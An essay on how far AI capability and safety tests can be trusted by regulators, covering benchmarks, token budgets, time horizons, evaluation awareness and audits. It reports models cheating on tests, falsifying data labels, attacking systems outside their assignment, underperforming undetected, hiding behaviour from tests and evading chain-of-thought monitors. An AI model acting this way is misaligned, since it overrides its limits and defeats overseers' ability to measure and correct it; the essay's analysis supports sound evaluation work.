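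Harnesses don't always matter this much. When METR moved its tests of software skills to a different system, it ran several models on both the old and new systems (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On its newer set of tasks, each of three models got almost the same estimate on both. ARC-AGI-3 may be unusually sensitive to the harness because a model can hardly play if it forgets what it learned a few moves earlier.

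### How much computing power to allow

Evaluators usually stop an attempt after a fixed number of tokens, to keep tests affordable and comparable. This made little difference for older models, which tended to get stuck early and waste any extra tokens. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular found that extra tokens now help models with hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve another 8% or so of the tasks.

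Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. An official who saw only the 5% figure could easily place the model on the wrong side of a safety threshold.

A single attempt costs little even with the extra computation. At 50 million tokens, AISI spent around $10 on an average attempt and never more than $60. Evaluators spend more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each, whereas a criminal needs only one success. A low-budget test may therefore understate what a model can do for ordinary criminals.

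AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to other subjects. In one test, a model has to take over a simulated network called The Last Ones, a task that would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. No model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. Larger budgets also raised scores in software engineering and mathematics, but on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes.

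AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different token budgets instead of one score. If the curve is flat at the end, the budget was probably large enough. If it is still rising, the last score understates what the model can do. Regulators could ask developers for such a curve, which would take little extra work because developers can already tell from the record of a long attempt how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded.

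### What a time horizon means

Many reports now summarise a model's ability as a *time horizon*. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled human. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours.

METR has about 230 tasks, from one-second questions to projects of more than 20 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how often a model succeeds at each and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as:

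p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. For an 80% chance of success, (t / h)^β has to equal 1/4, so:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6. The second case is close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With a lower β, success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. Models complete some very long tasks but also fail some short ones, so tasks must be much shorter to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%.

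The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* shows the same pattern in the raw results. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's data that would take a human more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

A model's success rate also varies widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with tasks in the mixed group. The 50% horizon is more relevant than the 80% horizon for a hacker who can make many attempts, and may even be too low. Even 80% reliability is poor for a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised.

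#### How firm the numbers are

In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the choice of tasks and to chance.

The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, but METR knows least about how long those tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks that should take a human eight hours or more, it had timed people on five. The other times are estimates. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed as 16 hours could plausibly take four.

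The choice of curve can also give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. A small difference between two models' 50% horizons is therefore weak evidence of which is better. METR also now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

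Token budgets also affect horizons. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI still uses the lower limit for some comparisons, because without it models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. That is reasonable for tracking progress between models, but the resulting figure is not an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

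### When the model cheats

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success, and cheating by models increasingly makes that difficult. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

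METR worked out the 50% horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | – |

None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would be most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. For example, finding hidden source code shows that a model can get around restrictions, which a regulator should want to know, but not that it can write the program.

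METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work. That conclusion is sensible, but it made an independent test depend partly on the developer's own results. METR also suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so a second team that worded them differently could find a different rate on the same tasks.

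### Errors in the questions

Sometimes the test itself contains errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

The extent of the errors in FrontierMath went unnoticed for a long time, even though mathematicians had reviewed every problem before release. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later reported known errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious assumption. In May 2026, after using AI models to help with the checking, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that about a third of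 the problems seemed to have fatal errors. If careful experts can underestimate the errors in their own test by this much, a regulator has no reason to assume that a less prestigious test is free of errors.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. This would be expected if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score by about the same amount. Errors in a test can make absolute scores wrong without changing how models compare, but that is little help to an official whose rules depend on an absolute score.

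#### Two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each of its 500 problems comes with automatic checks that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older test, and most leading developers adopted it. By early 2026 the best scores were about 81% and barely rising, and OpenAI investigated why.

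OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 coding problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In one problem, the checks required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, even if the problems OpenAI didn't examine are all sound. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%, so faults in the test caused at least part of the apparent slowdown.

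OpenAI also found that memorisation had raised scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce either the original repair or exact details of the task for some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised a requirement from the software's release notes that the task did not state. Nobody could have told from the final percentage how much faulty checks had lowered it or how much memorisation had raised it.

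OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. A few months later it examined that test too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 faulty tasks out of 731, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some checks were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

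By then the best model had scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Weak checks and copying could each explain some of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

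OpenAI's interest in blaming the tests when its models stop improving hardly applies to SWE-Bench Pro, where scores had more than tripled in eight months and OpenAI's audit contradicted its own advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit that also found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The lower figure makes sense because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

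A test can be free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*. A "reasoning" test has high construct validity if models do well on it because they are better at reasoning, and not for some other reason, such as having seen many similar puzzles.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews how 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences handle construct validity. It warns that tasks often have weak links to the ability they are supposed to measure, which can lead to poorly supported claims and bad policy. It also provides a checklist for people who design tests. The review covers published research, so it provides less evidence about the private tests that developers and public institutes use for dangerous capabilities. Those tests may be better, but outsiders have fewer ways to find out.

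*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two established methods for checking validity, both from the social sciences, to 56 AI benchmarks. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and *discriminant validity* means that tests of different abilities don't. Suppose a hacking test ranks models in the same order as a history quiz but in a different order from other hacking tests. It would fail both checks, and probably reflects a model's general quality more than its skill at hacking.

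METR has some direct evidence that its tests make models look more useful for real work than they are. Its test tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that people have to judge. In METR's original study, models did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, models scored substantially lower when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. This overestimate partly offsets the errors from weak elicitation. It matters less for hacking, where breaking in is a clear measure of success and the code doesn't need to be tidy.

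### Where tests can be trusted

Despite all these errors, different tests often show the same general trend. When METR re-estimated its 14 models, the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were very wide, so this is only modest reassurance. AISI and METR also found similar rates of progress using different tasks in different fields, which is stronger evidence. AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives METR's comparable figure for software engineering as about 4.2 months.

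The two organisations use similar methods, so they could share some errors. One such error may come from the token budget. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the trend it measured over the past year was about 60% steeper. Officials can be confident that these abilities are growing fast, but much less confident about the exact rate. Averages also hide exceptions, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

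Tests are most reliable when they show that a model has a dangerous ability. Once a model has taken over a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert 20 hours, it doesn't matter whether the harness was ideal or the budget large enough, because a better test could only have shown the model to be more capable. Someone still has to read the record of the attempt to make sure the model didn't exploit a fault in the simulation. That takes far less work than designing and running the evaluation, and an agency with a few good engineers could do it if the developer had to hand over the records.

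## Can tests show that a dangerous behaviour is absent?

Regulators also need evidence that a model will not do something dangerous once people are using it. Developers usually support this claim by showing that the model never misbehaved in many runs of a test. How much this proves depends partly on the number of runs and partly on whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

### How many clean runs are enough?

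Suppose a model misbehaves at random in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it behaves well in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean record becomes implausible, and usually draw the line at a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The derivation uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small.

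An evaluator who has seen 1,000 clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, can rule out a failure rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that bound allows anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about 3 million clean runs and still allows up to ten failures a day. AISI spent around $10 on an average attempt at its long hacking tasks, and at that price 3 million runs would cost $30 million. Short chat questions cost far less, so a tight bound is much more affordable for a chatbot's answers than for an agent's behaviour over several hours of work.

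A small test can easily miss a rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have found no falsification 84% of the time, and a test of 1,000 runs 18% of the time. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a test of that size was enough to detect the behaviour.

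### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and come from the mix of situations in which people will use the model. An evaluator who asks one question 1,000 times learns little about how the model answers other questions. Matching the mix is hard because nobody can list all of a general-purpose model's uses in advance.

Apollo also ran its task with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. Astra then produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.015%. The rate with the ordinary prompt was eleven times higher than this bound. An evaluator who had used only the prompts with this explanation would have calculated a bound that was correct for those prompts but far too low for the task.

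Two tests of whether Astra attacks systems outside its assignment had results that differed even more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took some very hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. AISI simulated hacking problems in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

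OpenAI acknowledges that the result of zero in its own test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. It expanded its warnings about this on 9 September 2026, six days after first publishing the results. AISI's result of 12% is a good reason to take the warning literally. Both tests measured much the same misconduct by the same model, and an official who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem was solved.

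### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

Evaluators can get more out of a small test than a count of failures. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that it refuses today may produce a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance for each test question and call it the question's *elicitation probability*. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. Their forecast has the form:

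−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Q(n) is roughly the highest elicitation probability among n questions, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions, meaning the one most likely to produce a harmful answer, has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so (10⁻⁶). The worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance (10⁻³), so the exponent halved when the number of questions grew tenfold. The formula predicts that the exponent will halve again with each further tenfold increase, which raises the chance to about 3% for the worst of 10,000 questions (10⁻¹·⁵) and 18% for the worst of 100,000 (10⁻⁰·⁷⁵). An evaluator who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no harmful answer.

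Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, using questions that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

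A factor of ten is a crude margin, but the forecast is much more useful than a report that nothing went wrong in 900 attempts. The method would be harder for an outsider to use than for a developer. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the chance of particular words from the model's internal word probabilities, while someone with ordinary chat access would have to ask each question many times. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Real attackers do adapt, so the forecast is a better guide to careless misuse than to determined misuse.

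### Can a model recognise a test?

Even a test that copies real use perfectly is informative only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. A model with this ability might behave well only when it recognises a test, or it might behave worse in a test than elsewhere because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

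In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work.

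Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and corrected two faults in the method. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, but questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. The choice of real-use records also affects the score, because models judge partly by writing style. In one experiment, every model rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a collection with many of them gives a different score from one with few.

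Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at recognising tests when asked, on 746 records with up to five questions chosen separately for each model. The newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

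Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it distinguishes tests from real use without asking it. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, and a *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict one fact from them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance). This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that the difference affects their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that how well a model recognises a test can be a poor guide to how much it changes its behaviour as a result. A high detection score is therefore a reason to doubt tests that found no dangerous behaviour,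 but it isn't evidence that the model is faking good behaviour.

#### What testers reported in 2026

Developers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They count how often the model writes that it may be in a test.

| Model and setting | Who measured | Runs with such a remark |
|---|---|---|
| several models, original records of OpenAI staff's coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.76% |
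| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulation of those tasks | OpenAI | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulation of those tasks | OpenAI | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, tests for deception, extra-high effort | Apollo | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tests for deception, extra-high effort | Apollo | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tests for deception, maximum effort | Apollo | 50.6% |

OpenAI designed its simulation to be hard to recognise. It took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had the models Astra and Sol each write the next turn while another model imitated the tools. When a judge model was shown a real record and one simulated with Astra and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, and Sol received 73.

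OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it recognised the simulation more often. But OpenAI could not leave out any tasks in which a model recognised the simulation without mentioning it.

Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed in Astra were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developer's intentions). Apollo had three days with the model, and Astra mentioned being in a test in up to half the runs. An official who read only the misbehaviour rates would have found them reassuring.

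AISI had the opposite problem, because its test found misconduct that might not occur outside a simulation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks other people's systems only when it has correctly worked out that they aren't real, AISI's figure of 12% overstates the danger. AISI didn't yet know whether it does. It noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly said that parts of their surroundings were simulated before they overstepped their limits. A model that mistakes real systems for a test can damage them, so a regulator shouldn't dismiss misconduct just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

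Counts of written remarks also understate awareness. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and not always put into words. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more remarks about testing than for earlier models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of another new model, cautions that a lack of such remarks doesn't show that a model is unaware. Developers therefore can't use a low percentage to show that a model was fooled, but they can use the percentages to spot unrealistic tests, since a test that draws far more remarks than ordinary use probably looks artificial.

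### What a clean result is worth

An invented example shows how much hiding matters. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some hidden property, such as an objective its developer didn't intend. A test detects the property 90% of the time unless the model hides it, and never gives a false positive. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the property and 900 wouldn't.

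If no model hides the property, the test detects it in 90 of the 100 models that have it and misses it in 10. The 900 models without the property also pass, so 910 models pass. A pass therefore lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model has the property from 10% to 10/910, or 1.1%.

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 models with the property always hide it in tests, and so pass. The test catches 45 of the other 50, so 55 models with the property pass, along with the 900 without it. The chance that a model that passes has the property is now 55/955, or 5.8%.

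| Clean tests in a row | Chance of the property if no model hides | Chance if half of those with it always hide |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 5.3% |
| any further number | falls towards zero | stays at 5.3% |

More tests soon remove the models that don't hide, but never the 50 that do. The chance therefore can't fall below 50/950, or 5.3%. With h for the share of models with the property that always hide it, and q for the starting probability, the floor is:

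floor = qh / (qh + 1 − q)

If h is 10% instead of 50%, the floor falls to 1.1%. If every model with the property hides it, the floor stays at the original 10% and the tests have provided no information. A regulator who has already seen a few clean tests therefore learns more from evidence about h than from more tests of the same kind. The percentages for Astra don't give a value for h, because a model can remark that it is in a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

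The example also assumes that a model hiding the behaviour never shows it during a test. If the model shows it once in 1,000 runs, enough runs will eventually reveal it, and the rule of three applies again. The floor therefore applies to models that recognise every test an evaluator can devise.

### Which claims can tests support?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) turn this problem into a general argument about regulation. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control and can't help cause a catastrophe, but evaluators mostly supply records of what the model did in tests. A model that hides an objective during tests produces the same record as a model that never had one, so evaluators can't use the record to tell them apart.

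Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that tests are often good enough for moderate risks that an evaluator can break down into specific questions. They sort claims as follows.

| Claim | Tests of behaviour | Evidence from the model's internals |
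|---|---|---|
| the model's bias or robustness stays within stated limits | sufficient | not needed |
| the model has a certain capability | sufficient | not needed |
| the model has no hidden objective | insufficient | needed |
| the model does not deceive | insufficient | needed |

Defenders of testing can point out that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and statistical bounds. Seth and Sankarapu reply that products such as cars and drugs fail in better-understood ways than AI does. An aircraft wing also can't detect that it is being tested, which seems the more important difference here.

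The core argument is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. Two records are identical only if the hiding is perfect. In the worked example, half of the models with the property hid it, yet a clean test still cut the probability from 10% to 5.8%, so the test did provide evidence. Seth and Sankarapu also read a lot into the laws, since neither Article 55 of the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires proof that a hidden objective is absent. They acknowledge that their comparison of laws with available evidence rests partly on their own judgement.

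Their table is still useful to an official reading a developer's report. Test records can support the claim "Our tests found no sign of deception", but not the much stronger claim "The model is not deceptive". The same caution applies to claims that a model lacks a capability, where weak elicitation adds to the uncertainty even if the model hides nothing.

### Looking inside the model

If behavioural tests can't settle the question, the obvious alternative is to inspect the model itself. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a blind auditing game, in which teams tried to identify a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team without access to the data.

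The experiment is good evidence that auditors with deep access can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that the interpretability tools helped, because the less successful team lacked the training data as well as the tools. Reading that data may be enough to reveal the objective. The auditors also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, a team that finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the search failed.

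Seth and Sankarapu also cite experiments in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is impressive, but when deception is rare, most of the flagged answers will be honest. Suppose that 100 of a million answers are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them finds 95, but it also flags about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers is deceptive. The probe would narrow a million answers down to about 10,000, which people would still have to check.

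Both results depended on access that outside evaluators don't normally get, such as access to the model's weights, its activations and specially prepared data. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a verifier would reproduce a developer's findings on secure hardware without seeing the weights. Each claim would need three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that switches off parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They think probes and smaller switching-off experiments are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe the full set as aspirational for models with 405 billion parameters or more, so the models that regulators worry about most are probably out of reach for now.

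#### How often does an audit find what is there?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing methods on a much larger scale. They trained each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

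| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| conversation, plus records from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| conversation, plus a tool that shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| conversation, plus a helper model that writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The most successful tool in the table needs no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the internals helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from examples. Sheshadri and colleagues found that extra tools often hurt performance on the models that were hardest to audit.

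This doesn't refute the blind auditing game, because skilled people might do better than the automated auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that the auditor often used a tool too little or missed the useful part of what it returned. But the result counts against the idea that access to a model's internals is enough by itself. It also shows that questioning a model can uncover a good deal that the model has learned to conceal, which Seth and Sankarapu's argument tends to obscure.

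Even the best method missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of audits. A regulator who thought there was a 10% chance that a model had a hidden behaviour would still put the chance at about 4.5% after a clean result from an audit with that detection rate, on the generous assumption that there are no false alarms. Every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. In a real case, somebody would also have to find out which of the ten guesses was right, if any.

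#### A mathematical limit

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a hidden behaviour in a classifier that no efficient test of inputs and outputs can detect. For certain training methods, they proved that the trainer can plant one that even full inspection of the model and its training data can't reveal, but these methods are much simpler than those used for today's language models. Both results concern deliberate sabotage, so they don't imply that an honest company's model has undetectable faults. They do imply that no future testing method can be guaranteed to find everything a dishonest developer might have planted.

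### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Besides a model's behaviour and internals, evaluators can examine its chain of thought. This can reveal what answers and actions don't, such as that a model considered breaking a rule before deciding not to. Much of the evidence in this section comes from the chain of thought, including the counts of remarks about testing and OpenAI's flags for misconduct. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

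This evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the new model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI measured this by having a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. At most reasoning lengths, the second model did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's.

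Most of the difference came from shorter reasoning, as Astra often wrote little or nothing before it acted. When it wrote more, much of the difference disappeared, but in some tests it still gave an independent-sounding justification for an answer that a hint had influenced. OpenAI doesn't think this necessarily means the model was concealing anything. A model that can do more without writing down its reasoning will leave a shorter record even if it isn't concealing anything.

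OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform in tests when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI fairly notes that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, the comparison with Sol relies partly on monitors that read the chain of thought, and a model that writes less may be flagged less often for that reason alone. Astra's actions were somewhat easier to judge than Sol's when monitors saw only the actions, which counts against this explanation, but monitors with access to everything still generally did worse with Astra.

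The same problem affects measurements of evaluation awareness. If the next model mentions tests in 5% of runs instead of 50%, it may be less aware that it is being tested, or it may write out less of its reasoning. An official comparing the two figures would need to know how long each model's reasoning was, and preferably have evidence from the models' activations as well.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought, and it is investigating monitors that read a model's activations. It says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations. Regulators could ask OpenAI what that limit is and how the company measures it, before the next model approaches the limit.

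## What does a measured capability say about harm?

To estimate harm from a capability score, an official also has to know who would try to cause harm, what else they would need, how much the model would add, what the safeguards would stop and how much damage would follow. These questions fit into a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals attack one kind of company 100 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $15 million. If safeguards then block the model's help in 80 of the 100 attacks, those 80 still succeed 10% of the time and the other 20 succeed 15% of the time, so the expected harm is $11 million. But if the model also makes the crime look easy enough to double the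 number of attacks, the expected harm is $22 million, even if the safeguards still block the model's help in 80% of them.

| Question | Term it affects | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Who would try? | attempts | police, intelligence agencies, developers' monitoring of accounts |
| What else do they need? | probability of success | specialists in the crime, suppliers of materials |
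| How much does the model add? | probability of success, perhaps attempts | capability tests, trials with and without the model |
| What do the safeguards stop? | attempts and probability of success | attempts to defeat the safeguards of the released product |
| How large is the damage? | damage per success | past incidents, specialists' estimates |

Capability tests mainly help estimate how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Even for that purpose, they usually leave out the user, who may ask the wrong questions or carry out good advice badly.

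Officials can learn almost nothing from capability tests about how often people attempt misuse. Developers can sometimes learn this by monitoring how customers use their models. In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report that included several cases of scientific researchers using its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Developers can count only the attempts they detect, so the number of reported cases is a minimum.

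An average can also be misleading when the damage could be catastrophic. A hazard with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people has the same expected harm as one that reliably kills 100 people a year, but most governments would treat the two very differently.

### A trial in a real laboratory

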